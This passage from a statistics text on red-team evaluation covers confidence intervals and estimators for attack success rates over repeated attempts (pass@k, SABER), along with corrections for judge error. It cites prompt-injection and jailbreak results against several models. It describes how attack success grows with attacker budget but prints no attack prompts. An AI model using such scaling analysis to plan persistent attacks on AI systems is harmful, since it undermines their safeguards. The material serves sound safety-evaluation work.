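Because $F_1$ always rises with $F^*$, testers can also compute a Wilson interval for $F^*$ and transform its endpoints, as in the example with 50 attempts. Lam and colleagues applied both methods to a language model that searched forum posts for suggestions and made 77 correct detections, 44 false alarms and 10 misses. The F1 score was 0.740, with a delta interval from 0.674 to 0.807 and a transformed Wilson interval from 0.669 to 0.801. In their simulations with 25 to 5,000 items, both methods worked well in large samples, but in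 small samples the delta interval's coverage was far too low, while the transformed Wilson interval's coverage stayed near 95%.

The delta method applies to these measures, but Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples still holds. Takahashi and colleagues used a million simulated datasets for each case to measure the coverage of their 95% intervals for the average F1 score over three classes.

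| Items in the test | Three equal classes | One large class, well recognised | One large class, often missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.1% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 93.5% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| 500 | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.7% |

In the cases with one large class, each small class makes up a tenth of the items. A test with 25 items contains only two or three from each small class, which helps explain the low coverage.

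The Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues prefer for small tests extend easily to any function of the rates. To compare two models, the tester draws a few thousand pairs of plausible rates from the two beta distributions, computes the odds ratio for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. These intervals had good coverage at every sample size in the simulations, subject to the earlier caveat about the prior. An alternative based on Fisher's exact test, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, was too wide. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues compared the Bayesian interval only with the bootstrap, not with the delta method or the transformed Wilson interval.

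Differences in sampling design, as well as small samples, can make coverage wrong. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, tested Lam and colleagues' delta interval on a classifier with 60% precision and 90% recall and found coverage between 97% and 99%, which is too high. This happened because Lam and colleagues let the number of positive items vary from test to test, while Hsu and colleagues fixed it in advance.

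Suppose a tester chooses to test an attack filter on 60 attacks and 90 harmless prompts, and it flags 54 of the attacks and 36 of the harmless prompts. The F1 score is 0.72, and Lam and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval 0.163 wide. Applying the delta method to the two flagged counts, with the 60 and the 90 fixed, gives an interval only 0.117 wide. Both calculations use the delta method, but only the second uses variances that match how the tester collected the prompts. Its width is close to the average of 0.120 that Hsu and colleagues report for their method, which uses exact probabilities and had a coverage of 94.3%.

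## Success within k attempts

In the last section's example of fifty attempts, every prompt had the same chance of success. Real prompts differ in vulnerability, and an attacker can keep retrying the ones that fail. Success within $k$ attempts therefore depends on how vulnerability varies across prompts as well as on the average success rate.

Suppose that attacks never succeed on half the prompts in a population, and that each attempt on the other half has a 20% chance of success. The pooled single-attempt rate is 10%. Applying that rate to every prompt predicts that attacks will succeed on $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of prompts within ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because attacks succeed only on prompts in the second half, each with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. With fifty attempts, the pooled calculation gives 99.5%, although the true figure cannot exceed 50%.

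As before, let $\pi_i$ be the chance that one attempt on prompt $i$ succeeds. If attempts on a prompt are independent, the estimand is

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\mathrm{E}\bigl[1-(1-\pi_i)^k\bigr],$$

where the average runs over prompts. The curve $1-(1-\pi)^k$ bends downwards, so its average over differing prompts is lower than its value at the average prompt. The pooled calculation is right only if all prompts are equally vulnerable, and otherwise it is too high. At the other extreme, some prompts always yield and the rest never do, and extra attempts achieve nothing. A pooled rate of 10% is therefore compatible with anything from 10% to 65% within ten attempts.

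If an attacker draws a new prompt at random for each attempt, 65% is the correct chance of at least one success in ten, however vulnerability varies across prompts, as Feng and colleagues show for their own model. That figure suits a claim about an attacker who will accept any harmful answer, but $\mathrm{ASR@}k$ is needed for a claim about the share of prompts that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts.

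### Published figures

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5 provides data for checking the pooled calculation. It reports a test of prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads during a task contains hidden malicious instructions. The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The last column below shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

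| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if all scenarios were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

The pooled calculation is too high for all three models, and rounding of the single-attempt rates is too small to explain the gaps. An older result shows the error growing with $k$. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in another benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If all cases were equally vulnerable, the 4.7% rate would imply 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

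Two other tests in the system card show the variation between scenarios, because Anthropic counts both the successful attempts and the scenarios with at least one success. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. If the scenarios were equally vulnerable, that rate would almost certainly have produced at least one success in all 40, but only 23 had one. For Claude Opus 5, the rate was 0.56%, at which about 27 equally vulnerable scenarios would be expected to have at least one success, but 13 did.

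The most extreme case is a test in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. About 15 of 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, a rate of 0.54%, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The naive standard error is 0.14 percentage points, while the clustered standard error is 0.54 percentage points, as large as the rate.

### Why plugging in each prompt's rate fails

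A tester can avoid the pooling error by estimating each prompt separately. If $c_i$ of the $m$ attempts on prompt $i$ succeed, the plug-in estimate for that prompt is $1-(1-c_i/m)^k$, and the tester averages these estimates over the prompts. This average is biased in the opposite direction from the pooled estimate, and the bias can be very large when $k$ exceeds $m$.

If a prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. A test can estimate this chance from 20 attempts by using the observed success rate in place of the 1%. In 82% of such tests, no attempt succeeds and the estimate is 0%. In the rest, the observed rate is at least 5% and the estimate is above 99%. The average estimate over repeated tests is only 18%.

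The cause is again the downward bend of the curve, which now acts on the sampling error of $c_i/m$ instead of on real differences between prompts. More attempts reduce the bias slowly. With 500 per prompt, five times $k$, the estimate still averages 60% instead of 63%. A model would therefore seem more vulnerable just because a tester had tried each prompt more often.

### The combinatorial estimator

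Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, solved this problem for programming tests, where the same quantity is called pass@k. Their estimator for one prompt is

$$\hat{s}_i=1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ recorded attempts, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. So $\hat{s}_i$ is the share of those choices that include at least one success. With two successes in 20 attempts and $k=10$, $\hat{s}_i$ is 76%, while the plug-in estimate is 65%.

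The estimator is unbiased because it is an average of unbiased estimates. If $k$ of the $m$ attempts are chosen before the test, they all fail with probability $(1-\pi_i)^k$, which is the quantity to estimate, so the indicator that they all failed is an unbiased estimate of it. The fraction in the formula averages this indicator over every possible choice of $k$ attempts. The choices overlap, so the indicators are correlated, but correlation does not change the expected value of an average. The plug-in formula instead corresponds to drawing $k$ attempts *with* replacement from the recorded ones, so it can count the same attempt more than once.

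The binomial coefficients get very large, so Chen and colleagues compute the fraction as a product, $\prod_{j=m-c_i+1}^{m}(1-k/j)$, which is zero if fewer than $k$ attempts failed. They used 200 attempts per problem for values of $k$ up to 100. Their model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% within 100. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them within 100 attempts.

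The estimator requires $m\ge k$ because it uses subsets of $k$ attempts chosen from the $m$ observed. Every unbiased estimator based on $c_i$ has this requirement, since the expected value of any function of $c_i$ is a polynomial in $\pi_i$ of degree at most $m$, while $1-(1-\pi_i)^k$ has degree $k$. To estimate success for $k>m$, a tester has to make more attempts or assume something about how vulnerability varies.

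### Prompts are the units of the interval

The estimate of $\mathrm{ASR@}k$ is the average of the per-prompt scores $\hat{s}_i$. If the $n$ prompts are independent, its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which is the clustered standard error with one cluster per prompt.

Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts from the half-and-half population and makes 20 attempts on each. For $k=10$, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.46, so the standard error is 4.6 points and a typical 95% interval runs from 36% to 54%. A tester who pooled the 2,000 attempts, found a rate of 10% and applied the delta method to $1-(1-\hat{p})^{10}$ would report a narrower interval, 60% to 70%, that excludes the true value of 45%.

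As with a single-attempt rate, more attempts per prompt reduce the standard error only slightly. It is 5.0 points with ten attempts per prompt, the minimum for $k=10$, and would be 4.5 points with unlimited attempts.

As in the earlier examples, the interval has zero width if no attack succeeds. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, reported an interval from 0% to 0% in such a case and added an exact upper bound of 3.6%, which is the two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit for no successes among 100 prompts. When $m=k$, each score is 0 or 1, so testers can use a Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval with the number of prompts as $n$. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 computer-use scenarios, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.2% to 34% if the scenarios are treated as a random sample.

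### A model for larger budgets

Feng and colleagues predict success beyond the observed attempts with their method, SABER. They assume that the chances $\pi_i$ follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average chance is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have chances close to zero.

If $\pi_i$ comes from this distribution and the $m$ attempts are independent given $\pi_i$, the number of successes $c_i$ follows a beta-binomial distribution:

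$$\Pr(c_i)=\binom{m}{c_i}\frac{\mathrm{Be}(c_i+\alpha,\;m-c_i+\beta)}{\mathrm{Be}(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad \mathrm{Be}(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Multiplying these probabilities over the prompts gives the likelihood, and a computer finds the values $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ that maximise it. This is better than fitting a beta distribution to the observed shares $c_i/m$, because it allows for the chance in each share. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts counts as evidence of a low $\pi_i$, not as proof that $\pi_i$ is zero.

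Averaging $(1-\pi)^k$ over the beta distribution gives the prediction:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}\approx1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

SABER's plug-in estimate is the approximation on the right with fitted values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $k$, the share of prompts still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. Replacing $k$ with $k+\beta+(\alpha-1)/2$ makes the approximation more accurate for small $k$ or large $\beta$.

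Because the exponent is separate from the average single-attempt success rate, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.16 and 0.37 to two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted parameters imply average single-attempt success rates of about 27% for the first and 15% for the second, but the second had the higher success rate by the 15th attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, the first attack succeeded on 75% of the prompts and the second on 93%. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

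SABER's second estimate starts from the success rate that the tester has already observed within $m$ attempts. Dividing the approximate formula for $k$ by the one for $m$ removes $\beta$ and leaves

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}k}=1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimate. It was the most accurate version in most of their tests, and they suggest that anchoring partly corrects for prompts that do not follow a beta distribution.

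Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed the same beta-binomial fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, with the exact average in place of the power-law approximation. They also explain why it is risky to extrapolate from a straight line through the observed success rates on logarithmic axes, which had been the most common method. Ordinary regression does not account for the correlation between rates for different $k$, which come from the same attempts, or for their unequal variances. The early part of the curve can also have a different slope from the later part. Suppose the unbroken share is $0.9/k+0.1/k^{0.1}$. A line through the logarithms of its values at $k=1$ and $k=10$ predicts 99.5% success within 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 94.9%.

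### How well the predictions did

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench prompts, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each prompt to establish the true $\mathrm{ASR@}1000$, then predicted that value from a sample of 100 of those attempts per prompt, repeating the sampling five times. The average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for the anchored estimate and 12.04 points for the prompt-by-prompt plug-in estimate.

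Most of the improvement came from removing the plug-in's downward bias. In one combination, the true rate was 75.2%, the plug-in estimated 63.4% and SABER estimated 74.3%. SABER's remaining errors were partly systematic. Its average prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the worst case, the true rate was 88.6%, but SABER's predictions averaged 82.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between draws.

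Each draw took new attempts on the same prompts, so the errors do not show how the predictions would vary with different prompts. A separate experiment fitted the model to only some of the prompts and predicted the rate for all of them. The average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 prompts to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Neither experiment measured how often SABER's confidence intervals contain the true rate.

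The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. Where it fit poorly, too many prompts had observed rates near 0% or 100%. Passing the test gives only limited support for the prediction at 1,000 attempts, because that prediction depends on prompts with success chances well below 1%, and 100 attempts provide little information about those.

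### The standard error of the exponent

SABER's intervals use the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the fitted values. A sharp peak means that nearby values explain the data much worse, so the estimates are precise. Let $\psi'$ be the trigamma function, the second derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The entries of the information matrix are

$$\begin{aligned}
I_{\alpha\alpha}&=n\bigl\{\psi'(\alpha)-\psi'(\alpha+\beta)+\psi'(m+\alpha+\beta)-\mathrm{E}[\psi'(c+\alpha)]\bigr\},\\
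I_{\beta\beta}&=n\bigl\{\psi'(\beta)-\psi'(\alpha+\beta)+\psi'(m+\alpha+\beta)-\mathrm{E}[\psi'(m-c+\beta)]\bigr\},\\
I_{\alpha\beta}&=n\bigl\{\psi'(m+\alpha+\beta)-\psi'(\alpha+\beta)\bigr\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariance of $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$. In particular,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)\approx\frac{I_{\beta\beta}}{I_{\alpha\alpha}I_{\beta\beta}-I_{\alpha\beta}^2}.$$

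All three entries are proportional to $n$, so the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Extra attempts per prompt again reduce it only up to a limit.

For the plug-in estimate, Feng and colleagues propose a delta-method interval. If $\hat{F}_k$ is the predicted share of prompts still unbroken after $k$ attempts, the derivatives of its logarithm are

$$a=\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\log k,\qquad b=\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\beta),$$

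where $\psi$ is the first derivative of $\log\Gamma$, and the standard error of the prediction is

$$\hat{F}_k\sqrt{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)+b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)+2ab\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\alpha,\hat\beta)}.$$

The covariance is positive and $a$ is negative for large $k$, so the last term makes the interval narrower.

### What the anchored interval leaves out

For the anchored estimate, Feng and colleagues use the shortcut from the last section and transform the two ends of a normal interval for $\alpha$:

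$$1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}m)\left(\frac{m}{k}\right)^{\hat\alpha\,\pm\,1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(\hat\alpha)}.$$

Suppose a test with 100 attempts per prompt gives an $\mathrm{ASR@}100$ of 70% and an exponent of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.3\times10^{-0.4}$, or 88.1%, and the interval runs from 85.0% to 90.5%.

This calculation treats the 70% as exact. If the claim is about a wider population of prompts, the 70% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/159}$, or 3.6 percentage points, with 159 prompts. Feng and colleagues' standard error for $\hat\alpha$ already allows for the random selection of prompts, so the interval accounts for this error in the exponent but not in the 70%.

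The delta method can include both. Let $F_m=1-\mathrm{ASR@}m$ be the unbroken share after $m$ attempts and $L=\log(k/m)$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx \hat{F}_k\sqrt{L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat F_m)}{F_m^2}-\frac{2L\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\alpha,\hat F_m)}{F_m}}.$$

In the example, uncertainty in the exponent alone gives the prediction a standard error of 1.4 points. The anchor contributes another 1.4 points, because the formula multiplies its error of 3.6 points by 0.4. If the two errors were independent, the combined standard error would be 2.0 points and the interval would run from 84% to 92%.

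The estimated exponent $\hat\alpha$ and unbroken share $\hat F_m$ are correlated, because both come from the same prompts. A sample with unusually many resistant prompts gives a high unbroken share and a low exponent. Both errors lower the prediction, so they add up. For a beta distribution that matches the example, with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta$ about 5.5, the Fisher information implies a correlation of about −0.85 between the two estimates. The standard error is then 2.7 points and the interval runs from 83% to 93%, about twice as wide as the original. The plug-in estimate has nearly the same standard error, 2.6 points, once its own covariance is included. So anchoring may reduce the bias from a poorly fitting distribution, but it does not provide the extra precision that its published interval suggests.

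Uncertainty in the exponent matters even more when a tester turns the question round and asks how many attempts an attacker needs to break a share $\tau$ of the prompts. Solving the anchored formula for $k$ gives

$$k_\tau=m\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR@}m}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}.$$

For 95% of prompts, the example gives about 8,800 attempts. The two ends of the interval for $\alpha$ give 3,700 and 38,000, even with the 70% treated as exact. Feng and colleagues' own checks of this formula were much less demanding. They used 200 attempts per prompt to predict budgets of 223 to 484, and were off by 4% to 19%. (They write that a small exponent makes the required budget modest, but their formula implies the opposite.)

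### More prompts or more attempts

A tester with a fixed total number of attempts must choose how many prompts to try and how many times to try each. Feng and colleagues calculated that, for 10,000 attempts with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, the standard error of the exponent is smallest at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. With fewer attempts per prompt, the tester learns too little about each one, and with more, the tester can try too few prompts.

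Real prompt lists are rarely that long. In the paper's HarmBench experiments, the split between prompts and attempts per prompt made little difference. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.15 points for 159 prompts with 50 attempts each and 2.27 points for 40 prompts with 200 each. With about 800 attempts, 80 prompts with ten attempts each had the lowest average error, 2.98 points. (These totals are the number of prompts multiplied by the attempts per prompt. The paper's table lists both as ten times larger.) A tester with a short list should therefore normally include every prompt and use the rest of the budget for repeated attempts.

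The attempts don't have to be spread evenly. A prompt that yields half the time will almost certainly yield within 100 attempts, so measuring its rate more precisely adds nothing to the estimate. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for the plug-in estimate with many attempts, the best number on prompt $i$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\pi_i(1-\pi_i)^{2k-1}}.$$

A prompt should get the most attempts when its chance of success per attempt, $\pi_i$, is $1/(2k)$. For $k=100$, a prompt with a 0.5% chance should get about 32 times as many attempts as one with a 5% chance.

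The tester does not know these chances, so Kazdan and colleagues make each new attempt on one of the prompts that have looked hardest so far. The beta-binomial likelihood remains valid under this rule and when prompts receive different numbers of attempts. The combinatorial estimator becomes biased if earlier outcomes determine when the tester stops. In simulations with a few very hard prompts among many easy ones, the adaptive rule gave much better predictions than spreading attempts evenly across prompts, but on real data its benefit was hard to isolate.

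All of these methods require independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues therefore exclude attacks that learn from earlier failures, because their chance of success changes between attempts. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, instead counts each multi-step adaptive attack as one trial with its own budget. The estimand is then the probability of success within $k$ complete attacks, and testers need to repeat the complete attack to estimate it.

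### Prompts that never yield

Under a beta distribution, every prompt has some chance of yielding, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as $k$ grows. A real system may block some prompts every time, for example with a filter that follows a fixed rule. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case. If a share $w$ of prompts never yields and the rest follow a beta distribution, then

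$$\mathrm{ASR@}k\approx(1-w)\left[1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}\right],$$

which levels off at $1-w$. In the earlier example, 30% of prompts were unbroken after 100 attempts, and the ordinary model predicted 88% success within 1,000 attempts and 95% within 10,000. If half of those unbroken prompts never yield, the rate cannot exceed 85% with any budget.

*Depth, Not Breadth* fitted a version of this extension to data in which many prompts never succeeded in 100 attempts. The fit was still poor because a single beta distribution could not represent both the prompts that succeeded on nearly every attempt and the long tail that rarely succeeded.

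It is hard to estimate $w$, because a resistant prompt looks much like an invulnerable one.

| True chance per attempt | No success in 100 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 39% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

A prompt that is still unbroken after 100 attempts could belong to any of the three rows, but the rows imply very different results for 1,000 attempts. The number of unbroken prompts shows how many have a low chance of being broken, but not how low that chance is. Any estimate of how low it is depends on the assumed form of the fitted distribution.

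On any single prompt, the probability that all $k$ attempts fail falls exponentially with $k$, but the unbroken share averaged over prompts often falls much more slowly, as a power of $k$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that, under mild conditions, this share falls like $k^{-b}$ if and only if the density of $\pi$ near zero is proportional to $\pi^{b-1}$. A beta distribution has this shape with $b=\alpha$, which is why $\alpha$ is the exponent in SABER. The exponent depends only on this lower tail, so the distribution of the easier prompts does not affect it.

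The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in earlier tests on 159 HarmBench prompts, where success against it rose faster than any power law allows. Every prompt succeeded within the attempts made, so there was no tail of extremely resistant prompts to slow the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers take more interest in striking patterns. Neither reason guarantees that a new set of prompts will have the same kind of tail.

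A tester can report a lower limit without relying on the tail. Success within $k$ attempts never falls as $k$ grows, so a lower confidence limit computed from the observed $\mathrm{ASR@}m$ is also valid for any larger number of attempts. If 70% of 159 prompts are broken within $m$ attempts, the lower end of the Wilson interval is 62%. This is much lower than the 88% predicted for 1,000 attempts, but it requires no assumption about how often further attempts would succeed on the unbroken prompts.

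Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mislabel a failure as a success, and one such error is enough for a prompt to count as broken. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests repeatedly, the measured success rate was 100% using a rule that checked only for refusal phrases, 50% using a language-model judge, and 42% based on the researchers' informal reading.

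## When the judge makes mistakes

The intervals so far treat every label as correct. If a judge mistakes 5% of failed attacks for successes, a model that resists every attack will still have a measured attack success rate of about 5%, however large the test is. Testers can correct for such mistakes by estimating how often the judge makes them from a calibration sample, a set of outcomes labelled by both people and the judge. The size of that sample often limits the precision of the corrected rate more than the number of attacks does.

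### From the judge's rate to the true rate

Take a successful attack, however the test defines success, as the positive class and the human labels as the truth. The judge's sensitivity, $s_1$, is the probability that it labels a real success as a success. Its specificity, $s_0$, is the probability that it labels a real failure as a failure. The judge's rate $q$, the share of outcomes it labels successful, consists of the real successes it recognises and the failures it mistakes for successes:

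$$q=s_1p+(1-s_0)(1-p)=(1-s_0)+(s_1+s_0-1)\,p.$$

Solving for $p$ and putting in sample values gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{\hat{q}+\hat{s}_0-1}{\hat{s}_1+\hat{s}_0-1}.$$

The denominator is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random.

Suppose a judge labels 120 of 1,000 attacks successful. In a separate calibration sample, it correctly labels 90 of 100 real successes and 95 of 100 real failures. The corrected success rate is $(0.12-0.05)/0.85$, or 8.2%. By this estimate, about 82 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded. The judge labelled about 74 of those correctly and mislabelled about 46 failures as successes.

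### Why false positives matter most when successes are rare

The judge's rate differs from the true rate by $(1-s_0)(1-p)-(1-s_1)p$. When $p$ is small, nearly all outcomes are failures and there are few real successes to miss. Even a low error rate on failures therefore produces many false successes, with few missed successes to offset them. The table uses the judge from the example.

| True rate | Judge's rate | Share of judged successes that are real |
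|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |

This judge overstates true rates below 33% and understates those above it. It also makes good defences look less effective than they are. If a defence cuts the true rate from 10% to 1%, the judge's rate falls from 13.5% to 5.9%, so a 90% reduction looks like a 57% reduction.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI compared their judge with human labels on 600 outcomes. The judge mislabelled 2.3% of the failed attacks and 23.6% of the successful ones. With those error rates, a true success rate of 1% would appear as 3%, and one of 50% as 39%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false-positive rates alongside sensitivity for this reason.

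### The variance, term by term

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the delta method to find the standard error of the corrected rate. The estimate depends on three sample shares, and its partial derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial q}=\frac{1}{J},\qquad\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_0}=\frac{1-p}{J},\qquad\frac{\partial p}{\partial s_1}=-\frac{p}{J}.$$

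The three shares come from separate outcomes, so there are no covariances. With $n$ attack outcomes, $n_0$ human-labelled failures and $n_1$ human-labelled successes, squaring each derivative and multiplying by the binomial variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p})\approx\frac{1}{\hat{J}^2}\left[\frac{\hat{q}(1-\hat{q})}{n}+(1-\hat{p})^2\,\frac{\hat{s}_0(1-\hat{s}_0)}{n_0}+\hat{p}^2\,\frac{\hat{s}_1(1-\hat{s}_1)}{n_1}\right].$$

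If the attack outcomes are clustered, the clustered variance of $\hat{q}$ replaces the first term. In the example, the three terms contribute very unequally.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error from this source alone | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attack outcomes | 1.21 points | 21% |
| Specificity, from 100 failures | 2.35 points | 78% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 successes | 0.29 points | 1% |
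| Total | 2.66 points | 100% |

The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 13.5%. The uncorrected interval, from 10.0% to 14.0%, is much narrower but does not contain the corrected estimate of 8.2%.

Running more attacks barely narrows the corrected interval. With 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, it would still run from 3.5% to 12.9%. Keeping the 1,000 attacks and raising the number of human-labelled failures from 100 to 400 would narrow it to between 4.9% and 11.6%.

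### Adjusting for a small calibration sample

If the judge makes no mistakes on 100 human-labelled failures, the formula uses a specificity of exactly 100%, although by the rule of three the judge's false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

Lee and colleagues adopt an adjustment that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. It resembles the Agresti–Coull interval. With $z=1.96$, the adjusted shares are

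$$\tilde{q}=\frac{n\hat{q}+z^2/2}{n+z^2},\qquad\tilde{s}_0=\frac{n_0\hat{s}_0+1}{n_0+2},\qquad\tilde{s}_1=\frac{n_1\hat{s}_1+1}{n_1+2}.$$

These replace the original shares in the estimate and the variance, and the sample sizes become $n+z^2$, $n_0+2$ and $n_1+2$. The centre of the interval also moves by

$$2z^2\left[\tilde{p}\,\frac{\tilde{s}_1(1-\tilde{s}_1)}{n_1+2}-(1-\tilde{p})\,\frac{\tilde{s}_0(1-\tilde{s}_0)}{n_0+2}\right],$$

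which allows for the dependence of the estimate on uncertain error rates. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 1.5% to 12.8%. It is lower than the unadjusted one mainly because adding one mistake to the five observed ones raises the estimated false-positive rate from 5.0% to 5.9%.

Lee and colleagues measured the coverage of this interval by simulating a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each simulation used 1,000 test outcomes and 200 calibration labels split equally, and they ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. Coverage stayed close to 95% throughout. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out. Other combinations of 0.7 and 0.9 for sensitivity and specificity gave similar results. None of the simulated judges had a specificity above 0.9, so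 the simulations do not test calibration samples with only one or two false positives, which are common with a good judge.

On real human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, the intervals had coverage between 95% and 99%. But correction can make a comparison worse if there are few human labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the data used for calibration, the raw rates ranked six models correctly in 86% of random splits of the data, while the corrected rates did so in only 46%. With 40% used for calibration, the raw rates gave the correct ranking in 61% of splits and the corrected rates in 75%.

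### Dividing the labels between successes and failures

The 200 labels in the example would be more useful if more of them were failures. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

$$\frac{n_0}{n_1}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sqrt{\frac{s_0(1-s_0)}{s_1(1-s_1)}},$$

which here means 178 failures and 22 successes. Lee and colleagues simplify the ratio to $(1/q-1)\sqrt{(1-s_0)/(1-s_1)}$ for judges with few errors, and estimate the error rates from a pilot with, for example, ten labels of each kind. Their rule gives 168 failures and 32 successes. Either split lowers the standard error from 2.7 to 2.2 points.

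But testers cannot identify the real successes until people have labelled the outcomes. At a true rate of 8.2%, finding 100 successes would take about 1,200 human labels, more than the number of attacks in the test. A random sample of 200 outcomes would contain about 16 successes and 184 failures and give almost the same precision as the best split.

Checking only the outcomes that the judge flagged as successes is not enough to estimate its error rates, because that sample excludes the successes it missed and the failures it correctly left unflagged. The estimated sensitivity would be 100% and the estimated specificity 0%, whatever the judge's real error rates.

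If people do label a random sample, the tester may not need the judge. The share of successes among 200 random human labels has a standard error of 1.9 points, smaller than that of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate does better than the human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judged outcomes. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85.4% for the estimate to do better at even one true rate. When both are 95%, it does better only for true rates between 6% and 94%, and even when both are 99%, it does worse for rates below about 1%. None of the seven judge models they tested on chatbot votes was good enough, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

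### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate ignores the share of successes among the human-labelled outcomes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that share as well. It estimates how much the judge overstates the rate on the human-labelled outcomes, and subtracts this from the judge's rate on the rest. Let $\bar{y}$ be the human success rate in the calibration sample, and $\hat{q}_{\text{cal}}$ and $\hat{q}_{\text{test}}$ the judge's rates in the calibration sample and on the remaining outcomes. Then

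$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI}}=\hat{q}_{\text{test}}-(\hat{q}_{\text{cal}}-\bar{y}).$$

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$ that controls how strongly the estimate relies on the judge:

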